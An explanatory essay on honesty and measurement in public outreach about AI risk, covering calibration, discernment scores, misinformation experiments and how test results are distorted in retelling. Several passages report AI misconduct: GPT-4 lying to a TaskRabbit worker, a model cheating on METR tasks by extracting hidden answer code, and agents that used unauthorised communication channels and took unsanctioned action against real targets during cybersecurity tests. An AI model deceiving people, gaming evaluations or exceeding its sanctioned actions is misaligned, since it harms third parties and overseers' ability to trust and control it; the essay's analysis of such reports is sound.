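# Accuracy and Honesty in Public Communication about AI Risk

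## Why outreach about AI risk can mislead

Outreach about AI risk is communication about the dangers of artificial intelligence to people outside the field, including the public, students, journalists and officials. One example is a ten-minute video that explains to school pupils why an AI system might resist shutdown. Communicators want their audience to believe them, and most also want the audience to form accurate beliefs. But people can believe a message and still come away with a less accurate picture of the evidence than they had before.

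Epistemics means how well a person or group forms, tests and revises beliefs. A newsroom that checks its stories and corrects its errors has better epistemics than one that does neither. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. A pandemic with no survivors would be an existential catastrophe, unlike the deadly influenza of 1918. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, so someone who puts the chance at one in five has a p(doom) of 20%. In *Rob Miles Top AI Safety Communicator*, Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told Shapira that the people running AI companies themselves see a "double digit chance" of human extinction if they succeed.

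Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often such statements prove true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. Overconfidence is holding or stating a belief more firmly than the evidence supports, as when a forecaster keeps announcing a 95% chance but her records justify only 70%.

### Why some researchers fear advanced AI

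Miles explained the basic argument in *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), a Clearer Thinking podcast episode. AI systems keep getting more capable and people keep giving them more responsibility, so they will have a large effect on the future, good or bad. A system that acts as an agent chooses actions that advance some goal, and that goal may differ from the one its developers intended. While the system is weak or narrow, the mismatch does little harm. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beats any human, but only on a Go board. A general system would act in the same world as its operators, so it could anticipate their usual remedies, such as turning it off or correcting its goal, and plan around them, much as AlphaGo plans around an opponent's next move.

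Miles makes two claims that need different amounts of evidence. He believes that a bad outcome is the default. He also makes the more modest claim that nobody has a convincing technical argument that current methods produce systems that reliably act safely. A person can accept the modest claim and reject the bolder one, but headlines rarely distinguish between them.

Loss of control is only one of the dangers under discussion. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* summarises a long January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and lists two others: autocratic states that use AI for repression, and individuals who use it to make biological weapons. Some of the evidence now comes from real systems. In July 2026, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had used unauthorised communication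 channels during cybersecurity tests. The agents also attacked outside targets. The American Conservative's *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* quotes Amodei, who conceded that the economic damage was minimal but argued that a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, "could have caused catastrophic damage". An accurate message has to distinguish the attack, which was observed, from the catastrophe, which is an extrapolation, though perhaps a good one.

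### What makes the risk hard to describe accurately

Insurers can estimate the risk of house fires from past fires, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so there is no similar record to use. Someone with a p(doom) of 5% and someone with a p(doom) of 50% also both expect to be alive tomorrow, so surviving another day does little to show whose estimate is better. Overconfidence is usually checked by comparing a long run of forecasts with what happened, which isn't possible for the forecast that matters most. A speaker's record on smaller, nearer questions is some evidence, but it is indirect.

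Laypeople also cannot simply defer to the experts, who have disagreed throughout the public debate. *Diary of a Doomer*, a researcher's memoir of twelve years of argument about AI risk, recalls that Stuart Russell, co-author of the main AI textbook, began warning in 2013. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the leading figures in deep learning (the method behind today's systems), all played down the danger at the time. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Hinton and Bengio later changed sides. A speaker can thus find a distinguished scientist to support nearly any position, and reporting only that "leading scientists warn" or "leading scientists dismiss" gives a false picture when both are true in the same year, as they have been.

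The evidence also goes out of date unusually fast. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. His own position has changed as models have advanced. Business Standard reports that in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently as autonomous agents or carry out significant deception, he thought slowing development made little sense, but that in September 2026 he called the situation "totally different". A 2023 talk that reassured its audience by pointing to what models could not do may have been accurate at the time, but it can mislead people who watch the recording now.

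Speakers' own interests can also bias what they say about AI risk. Campaigning organisations need donations and staff. Company heads who ask for regulation may gain from it. TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* cites critics who argue that the rules Amodei wants would protect Anthropic's lead and hold back smaller competitors, and Quartz observed that his January essay "also reads as a positioning statement". People who dismiss the risk have stakes too. *Diary of a Doomer* suggests that deep-learning researchers, whose field had just begun to succeed, were reluctant to hear that success might be the problem. Firms that sell AI products also have an obvious reason to call them safe.

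None of this makes any particular claim false. The memoir answers the charge that extinction talk is a corporate scam by pointing out that AI safety existed before Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. That shows the companies didn't invent the worry, but not whether they now find it useful.

### Informing, persuading and recruiting

Outreach has at least three aims, which people often pursue all at once: informing, persuading and recruiting. Informing succeeds when the audience understands the evidence better, whatever it then concludes. Persuading succeeds when the audience adopts a conclusion or supports a policy, and recruiting succeeds when some of the audience join the work.

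In a 2023 online discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, one participant noted that many ordinary people already oppose building a godlike AI because they have seen films about Skynet, the military computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* series. He proposed that campaigners could win by telling them that "Skynet is actually happening". This is an efficient way to persuade people, since it builds on a picture they already have. But someone who wants to inform them has to correct much of that picture, because the worry Miles describes requires only a capable system and a goal that nobody intended, not malice or a robot army. A recruiter who used the same message with machine-learning students would probably fail to persuade them, since they know how the systems work and would think it sounded like a film plot.

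The participant made a serious argument that the Skynet picture would bring most people closer to the truth than specialists like to admit, and that specialists answer with 5,000-word essays nobody outside the field can follow. But a right conclusion held for a wrong reason is fragile. People may abandon it when someone explains what the film got wrong, and the Skynet picture also leads them to watch for the wrong signs. How much these problems matter depends on how audiences respond, which experiments can test.

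Persuasion can be honest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about advanced AI for two decades, announced in its communications strategy that it wants to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development, and that it would make the case bluntly: "We are simply telling the truth as we know it" (MIRI, 2024). Persuading people of the danger also leaves them better informed only if MIRI is right about it. The strategy also involves choosing what to leave out. MIRI planned a short book for general readers, published in 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a separate online reference for the nuance that the book would have to omit. Whether the book misleads people who read nothing else depends on whether the missing material would have changed their minds.

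For someone recruiting people into AI safety, fifty viewers who might change careers can be worth more than a million who won't. *Stop Chasing Views*, a post advising AI safety video makers, separates viewers who could move into the field full-time from those who might donate, vote or talk to friends. A commenter on *Why I'm Posting AI Safety Related Clips on TikTok* instead expected short clips to help mostly by raising public awareness.

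Many practitioners don't separate informing the public from growing the movement. Wilson defines AI outreach as informing and engaging the public "with the goal of growing the AI safety movement". By that definition, outreach fails when a listener follows every argument and comes away unconvinced, even though she may be the best-informed person in the audience.

### The early caution about publicity

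For years many people in the field preferred to say little in public, and the press gave them reasons to be cautious. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a conference on AI safety in San Juan, Puerto Rico, with about 70 researchers. To encourage candid discussion, it kept the media out and allowed nobody to share another participant's remarks without permission (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). Afterwards the institute published a mild open letter on research priorities.

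Some news coverage exaggerated the letter's warning, and an article rebutting that coverage then understated how concerned some of the people behind the letter were. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked CNET and BBC News for turning the letter into a doomsday warning without interviewing anyone behind it. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, told the magazine that the letter was meant to calm such fears, and that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million to hand out as grants for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the magazine had to correct its article, which had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence.

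Two years later, *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* offered a theory to support this caution. The post set out the thinking of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and from which many AI safety workers came. It ranks channels of communication by how well they preserve nuance, based on how many ideas a channel can carry, how deeply it can treat them, whether the speaker gets feedback, and whether the setting lets people change their minds. A long private conversation does well on these criteria, while a political row on Twitter fails all of them. The post's main example is "earning to give", the idea of taking a well-paid job in order to donate the income. The mass media reduced a philosopher's careful argument for it to "Join Wall Street. Save the world." The post argues that such coverage can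 make more people aware of an idea without making them like it, and so reduce the number who might ever adopt it.

The evidence for this was thin, consisting of some bad headlines and a model of how movements grow, with no measurement of what readers took away. The post grants that the articles probably reached vastly more people than the philosophy paper did. The Centre for Effective Altruism nevertheless drew a firm conclusion, and its *Models of Community Building* says that fidelity "pulls away from" the mass media and towards conversation in person and detailed research. *Revisiting EA's media policy* later argued that the movement had adopted these habits too quickly, without discussing the trade-offs, and that they were probably unofficial policy well before 2017. In 2018, MIRI also began keeping most of its research results private, as Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research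 group goes radio silent* (2018) reported. That decision concerned technical findings, but it further reduced public communication.

After ChatGPT drew public attention to AI risk, some insiders thought the field's earlier silence had been a mistake. In a 2023 discussion, the organiser of a volunteer team that answers questions about AI safety wrote that the field's thinkers had little faith in public debate and had sometimes discouraged broad outreach. Others replied that the field had been tiny and that the people who were good at explaining the subject had been doing so. One participant rejected the premise because extinction risk had by then become a semi-respectable concern among top researchers.

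Rob Miles told Clearer Thinking that if he makes a video about a subject, "I want that video to be the best video about ..." If he would send a curious person to someone else's video, he sees no reason to make his own. As a result, he throws out half-finished work and publishes irregularly. He can do this because donations and a grant fund the channel, so he doesn't need to chase views. He also thinks that other communicators simplify more than they have to.

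*How can I work on public AI safety outreach?*, a guide for newcomers, loosens Miles's rule a little. A video need only be the best for a particular audience, a podcast need only be quite good, and a talk can be less good still. The guide advises beginners to start with low-profile projects and ask people they trust for criticism. It also says that most people have already heard something about AI risk, so new outreach replaces an existing impression with a better or worse one, which weakens the old case for silence. Miles's rule addresses the danger of leaving a worse impression, but it only compares videos with each other, so a video can meet it and still be wrong.

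### From the 2023 statement to the calls for a slowdown

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that Meta's leaders did not sign.

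The statement was deliberately brief. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble explaining that experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might "open up discussion". Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". A single sentence let people who agreed on little else sign together, and it countered the claim that no serious scientist was worried. To allow this, it gave no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so a signatory with a p(doom) of 1% and one with 50% could both endorse it. The Center's press release went further than the text. Readers could easily take its headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", as a comparison of the sizes of two dangers, when the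 signatories had endorsed a claim about priorities.

The statement's effect on the public mood did not last. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024, often in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", and that discussion had since shifted to AI's opportunities. Yet he thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", as reported by SiliconANGLE (2026). If he is right, the warnings peaked when the evidence for them was weaker than it later became.

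By September the heads of the companies were giving the warnings themselves. On the 12th Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay asking the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Altman agreed, Musk posted "Dario is right", and Hassabis called it the right path. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that within nine hours the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace. Amodei also warned that, without sufficient safeguards, AI could within six to twelve months become able to direct swarms of agents powerful enough to take over large parts of the internet. The 2023 statement had avoided giving a date.

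Days earlier Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". He anticipated the suspicion that such warnings are marketing. In posts reported by TheWrap, he said that executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" and express the same fear more strongly in private. So the same people face accusations of both exaggerating their fear for commercial gain and understating it. An outsider would need to know what the executives think in private to decide which accusation is right, and so far there is little evidence of that beyond the word of people who have left.

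## How to tell whether a message made beliefs more accurate

Worry is the easiest effect of a talk or video about AI risk to measure, but it doesn't show whether the audience's beliefs became more accurate, because a false account of the danger can raise worry as much as an accurate one. For example, a class of pupils might watch a video about AI systems resisting shutdown, and their average agreement that AI threatens humanity might rise from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale. The same rise could mean that they understood why a system with a goal has a reason to stay switched on, or that they concluded chatbots are conscious and resent their owners. Pupils who arrived more frightened than the evidence warrants should also leave less worried, but a campaigner who counts only increases would record that as a failure.

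### Discernment

Researchers who test remedies for misinformation can mistake a fall in belief in false headlines for success when people have just stopped believing headlines in general. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, recommend measuring discernment, which is how much more people believe true claims than false ones. Participants rate how much they believe a mix of both, and researchers subtract the average rating of the false claims from the average rating of the true ones. Nobody yet knows whether some claims about AI risk are true, but some have much better evidence than others, so researchers can compare belief in supported and unsupported claims in the same way.

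Suppose an audience accepts 60% of supported claims and 40% of unsupported ones, and then sees one of two messages.

| | Before | After message A | After message B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| Average belief | 50% | 70% | 52.5% |
| Discernment | 20 points | 20 points | 45 points |

Message A raises average belief by 20 points and leaves discernment at 20, so it has made people more likely to agree with claims about AI, supported or not. Message B raises average belief by only 2.5 points but raises discernment from 20 to 45. A campaigner who asked only about supported claims would choose A, because it raised belief in those claims by 20 points and B raised it by 15.

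The subtraction gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims, but a researcher could choose other weights. Guay and colleagues note that people see far more true news than false, so a researcher might reasonably give belief in true claims more weight, provided the weights are fixed before the experiment. This choice can change which message scores better. If half the claims people see are supported, they judge 60% of claims correctly after message A and 72.5% after message B. If nine in ten are supported, they judge 76% correctly after A and 74.5% after B. A scores better once more than six in seven claims are supported, because people then see few unsupported claims that they could wrongly believe.

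Someone might accept a false claim because she can't tell true from false, or because she accepts claims too easily. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* calls the first low truth sensitivity and the second a low acceptance threshold. Message A mostly lowered the threshold, while message B improved sensitivity.

When people rate news on a scale, subtracting the average rating for fake items from the average for true ones can confuse a change in how people use the scale with a change in their ability to tell true from fake. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) shows this with a model that holds that ability constant and changes only how people use a seven-point scale. When the simulated participants spread their answers across the scale, the difference is about 1.0. When they mostly answer 1 or 7, it is about 2.2,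 which a researcher could mistake for a large improvement in ability. Higham and colleagues recommend a measure that uses only the order of the ratings. It amounts to the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one.

The conclusion from the example above holds under a similar check. Signal detection theory, the framework behind that measure, treats sensitivity as the distance between two bell curves, one for supported claims and one for unsupported ones. If the curves have equal width, as is usually assumed, sensitivity is 0.51 standard deviations before either message, 0.59 after message A and 1.20 after message B.

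### The Brier score

Discernment works for claims that people accept or reject. When people state probabilities, forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

Someone who says 90% for an event with a true chance of 60% scores 0.01 if it happens (a gap of 0.1) and 0.81 if it doesn't (a gap of 0.9). The expected score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Saying 60% gives a lower expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. In general, if the true chance is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The p(1 − p) comes from the event's unpredictability, and no forecaster can remove it. The (q − p)² is the penalty for stating a number other than the true chance, so a forecaster expects her best score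 when she states the chance she believes.

Someone who says 50% about the same event has an expected score of 0.25. A message that moves her from 50% to 90% therefore makes her forecast worse, because it moves her in the right direction but too far. In a survey of concern, the same change would appear as a gain.

A single event shows very little about whether a message made beliefs more accurate. When an event with a 60% chance of happening does happen, a person who said 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01, while a better-calibrated person who said 60% gets a worse score of 0.16.

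### Warnings that lower belief in true information

A true warning can leave people with less accurate beliefs. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested a short warning that computers can now make convincing videos of people saying things they never said. In their first experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Some saw the real recording and others a deepfake of it, with or without the warning above the video. Participants then rated their agreement that the video was fake on a seven-point scale. The warning raised that rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real video, so it made people more suspicious but no better at spotting the fake.

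The second experiment used real footage from 2002 of Mitt Romney, a Republican, promising to protect a woman's right to choose. The warning raised belief that the video was fake by 0.26 points. It also cut the share of participants who agreed that Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points, so fewer of them were right about his record. Ternovski and colleagues caution that they tested one alarming warning, placed directly above the video, and that other ways of informing people might not have this effect.

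*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants in six treatment groups each saw two posts on a mock Facebook page. Depending on the group, the posts fact-checked a claim, gave tips for spotting fake or biased news, or covered misinformation as a news story. They and a control group then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two false ones that the researchers had made up.

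In the United States, five of the six treatments lowered belief in the false statements, but four of the six also lowered belief in the true ones. Only the two kinds of fact-check improved discernment. In Poland, no treatment improved discernment, and news coverage worsened it when the coverage gave no sense of how limited misinformation is. None of the treatments had a statistically significant effect in Hong Kong. These results are narrower than the abstract's claim that "all interventions" reduced belief in false information and damaged the credibility of factual information. When the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. The original article declared no competing interests, but Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) later declared, in *Author Correction*, funding from Facebook's owner, Meta, and one author's commercial affiliation.

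Other research is more encouraging. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Inoculation uses games or videos to prepare people for misleading content before they meet it. It made participants better at telling reliable news from unreliable news without making them more sceptical overall. Higham and colleagues' objection to simple subtraction largely doesn't apply to this result, because the team used signal detection theory. *Combating misinformation* tested nine interventions on 33,233 Americans in an identical setting and also found that a wide variety of them improved discernment.

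It isn't settled why the results differ. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that some of the added scepticism may come from study design, for instance when participants see more false items than true ones. An excess of false items can't explain what Hoes and colleagues found, since their participants rated more true statements than false ones.

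How specific the advice is may matter more. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) tested brief tips on particular visual flaws in fake images. The tips improved detection without making people doubt authentic images. Ternovski and colleagues, by contrast, warned people that fakes exist but gave them no way to recognise one. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

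People are also less gullible than many communicators assume. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap, and they were somewhat better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. If the same holds for AI, a campaign that mainly teaches people to distrust reassuring claims from companies is addressing the smaller problem, which is believing false claims. But these experiments used news headlines, and many people have much less background knowledge about AI risk.

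A discernment test for AI risk would need to include both false claims that exaggerate the danger and false claims that play it down. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* shows why. It sorted statements by whether they were true and whether they supported or delayed climate action. One inoculation, focused on accuracy, made people slightly better at recognising false statements that favoured delay, but no better at judging false statements that favoured action or true statements of either kind. A researcher who had tested only false statements favouring delay would have reported that people had become better at judging climate claims in general.

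OpenAI's disclosure of July 2026 could supply items of all four kinds for an AI version:

- "OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets" is supported and alarming.
- "The attack caused catastrophic damage" is unsupported and alarming.
- "The economic damage was minimal" is supported and reassuring.
- "The agents never left the test" is unsupported and reassuring.

Someone has to decide which claims count as supported, and a campaign group that decides this for its own test can guarantee itself a good result. Asking people on both sides of the dispute to agree on the test items beforehand would reduce that problem, but it would also limit the test to undisputed claims.

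### Substitutes for an answer about extinction

Those disputed claims include the most important one, that AI may cause human extinction. Researchers have no record to check this claim against, so they have to measure something else and hope that it correlates with accuracy.

They could ask about nearer events. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which recruited 170 people, half of them subject experts and half superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term forecasts. They debated 59 questions about long-run existential risks, and the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. A study of outreach could likewise ask viewers to forecast what AI systems will do within a year, then compare the Brier scores of those who saw the message and those who didn't. This rewards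 only accuracy about the world, so it is the most objective of the substitutes. But two viewers can agree about everything that will happen in the next three years and still disagree about whether people could control a system far more capable than themselves.

The Brier score is also insensitive to errors about unlikely events. If an event has a 5% chance of happening, a forecast of 5% has an expected score of 0.0475 and a forecast of 1% has an expected score of 0.0491. A researcher would need several hundred independent questions to detect that fivefold error reliably, even though the difference between a 1% and a 5% chance of extinction would matter a great deal.

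Factual knowledge is quicker to test. Researchers can ask viewers what OpenAI disclosed, or whether current methods let developers check a system's goals. But a person can know many true facts and still have a distorted picture if the message supplied only the facts that favour one side. The deepfake warning was itself true. A quiz is more informative if it includes facts that the message left out and an opponent would have mentioned. Even then, it doesn't show whether viewers have drawn a sensible conclusion from what they know.

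Another test is to ask viewers for the best argument against the message's conclusion. People who hold the opposing view could judge whether each answer describes their position fairly, without knowing which message the writer saw. A viewer who passes at least doesn't agree with the message merely because she has never heard the other side. But fluent writers have an advantage, and a viewer can recite an objection without giving it any weight. The test can also give the wrong message a higher score when one side of a dispute is mistaken, because a viewer who learns a bad argument well gets a high mark.

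A person's probabilities are coherent if they fit together. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 can't be higher than the chance of one by 2100, since any catastrophe by 2050 is also one by 2100. Other conflicts take some arithmetic to find. Suppose a viewer gives a 40% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2050 and a 10% chance of catastrophe by then if it does. Together, these give a 4% chance of a catastrophe with human-level AI. If she also puts the total chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 20%, the other 16 percentage points must come from the 60% of cases without human-level AI. That implies a 27% chance of catastrophe in those cases, which would make weaker AI more dangerous than human-level AI. She probably doesn't believe that, and pointing it out would help her. But coherence rules out very little. A person who gives every catastrophe a chance of zero is coherent, and so is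 one who is certain that everyone will die in 2031.

The remaining substitute is closeness to expert opinion. Climate researchers have used a version of it. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, misleading articles that gave false balance to the two sides lowered people's estimates of how far climate scientists agree. This measure works because climate scientists strongly agree. AI experts are divided, and in the forecasting tournament the subject experts and the superforecasters disagreed substantially. Researchers can still check whether viewers know what experts think, using surveys such as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Measuring whether viewers agree with the experts is much worse, because in 2014 it would have rated people highly for sharing Hinton and Bengio's early lack of concern.

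These substitutes are better for detecting a bad message than for confirming a good one. A message has probably misled viewers if they leave with more false beliefs, contradictory probabilities and no idea what a critic would say. But viewers could do well on every measure and still have a p(doom) far from the truth.

### What a good study needs

A test of the school video would start by randomly assigning some pupils to a control group that doesn't see it. If researchers only question pupils before and after the video, they can't separate its effect from that of a news story that broke the same week or of answering the same questions twice. The control group also reads the news and answers the questions twice, so comparing the two groups deals with both problems.

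Some of the control pupils should watch a placebo film, which has the same length and tone as the real one but contains no relevant evidence. Pupils who have just watched a serious film about AI may guess that the researchers expect them to be worried and answer accordingly. If the placebo raises concern as much as the real film, the real film's argument didn't cause the increase. AI Impacts, a research group, included a placebo argument when it tested arguments about AI risk. Researchers also have to measure what pupils believe, not which film they prefer.

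The researchers should then ask the same questions again some weeks later. If Hoes and colleagues had stopped on the first day, they would have reported lasting changes in belief. A delay can also bias the results, because the pupils who return may be the ones who found the subject interesting, so the researchers have to report how many dropped out of each group. Ternovski and colleagues had this problem even within a single session. In the group that saw the real video without a warning, 4.9% of participants left before the end, compared with 1.8% in the other groups combined. They hadn't specified in their published plan how to handle this, so they used a cautious method, assuming the worst about the missing answers.

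Publishing such a plan in advance is called preregistration. It stops researchers from measuring ten things and reporting the two that improved. Hoes and colleagues preregistered their study, but they calculated discernment only because a reviewer asked for it. Before any pupil sees the video, a team testing an AI-risk video could name discernment as its main outcome and publish the list of claims, their weights and the rule for dropouts.

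## From a test result to a public claim

A message can mislead people because the claim it passes on may already be wrong. Most public claims about what AI systems do begin as a test result in a technical report. The testers summarise the report in a blog post or press release, journalists summarise the post, and an editor cuts the article down to a headline. These shorter versions often leave out the test's setting, the number of runs, what the result was compared with, and the instructions people gave the system. Losing any of these details can change what the result means.

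OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described the model trying to hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and pretending to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep bots out. The New York Times later repeated the story in an article on how AI could destroy humanity. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model, which couldn't do so itself. Retellings often omit both facts. The prompts and transcript aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie.

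### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI systems, publishes what may be the most widely shared graph of AI progress. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it should complete with a given probability, where length is the time a human expert takes. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

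A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long they take a person. People often take it to mean that the system can work alone for two hours, but models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. The two hours is also the time needed by someone new to the project, like a freelance contractor, and an employee who knew the code would need less.

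The 50% bar causes a worse misunderstanding, because "can do 12-hour tasks" sounds as if the model does them reliably. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and its odds of success double each time the task gets half as long. Its odds are even on 12-hour tasks, 4 to 1 (80%) on three-hour tasks, and 49 to 1 (98%) on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. Real curves have other slopes, and nobody has measured them well at high success rates. Thomas Kwa, who helped write the original time-horizon paper, explains for METR (2026) that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. He also notes that some tasks aren't worth automating if the success rate is below 98%.

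Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on whether someone checks the work. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published in the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, argues that this rate is transformative for a researcher who reviews each result and keeps the good ones, but disastrous for a company that sends the output straight to customers. The failures are also unevenly spread across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

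The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, and Kwa puts one 2025 model's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. Marcus observed in *The latest AI scaling graph* that METR's paper didn't claim its findings applied to tasks in general, but that social media posts about it did. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists cite the graph as proof that human-level AI is close, worriers cite it as evidence of an approaching apocalypse, and some chief executives have changed strategy because of it. The graph doesn't measure job losses or the likelihood of an AI takeover.

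Public claims usually leave out the margin of error too. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. The suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) calculates that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. So a headline that one model has overtaken another by 10% means very little.

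Kwa still defends the long-run trend, a doubling every six or seven months. The tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings, so a twofold error for one model hardly changes the slope. This is a good answer to doubts about precision, but it doesn't address the objections in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the people METR timed are a small, biased sample. If the tasks are contrived, the trend could be steady and still describe a kind of work that few people do.

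### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a lot of cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task rules out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

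| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

Scoring cheating as failure measures what the model achieved within the rules, while scoring it as success measures how often the model got the result by any means. Scoring it as success also gives an estimate far above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR calls its measurements unreliable. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust.

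A campaigner could therefore quote 270 hours and a company could quote 11.3, and both would mislead, even though METR published both numbers. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots. The sensible reaction is to doubt the scale. METR instead used OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't significantly beyond the best existing systems and couldn't fully automate AI research.

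Some of the coverage dropped METR's qualifiers. The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* added "more than any model before it". METR claimed only that the *detected* cheating rate was higher than for any *public* model it had evaluated with one particular testing setup. A model that cheated more but hid it well enough would have had a lower detected rate. The Decoder also called the evaluation independent, as METR does, but METR added that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but it still tells readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) shows that a short report can get the main points right. It put the dependence on scoring in its headline and explained that a time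 horizon isn't a running time.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no real-world harm from the actions.

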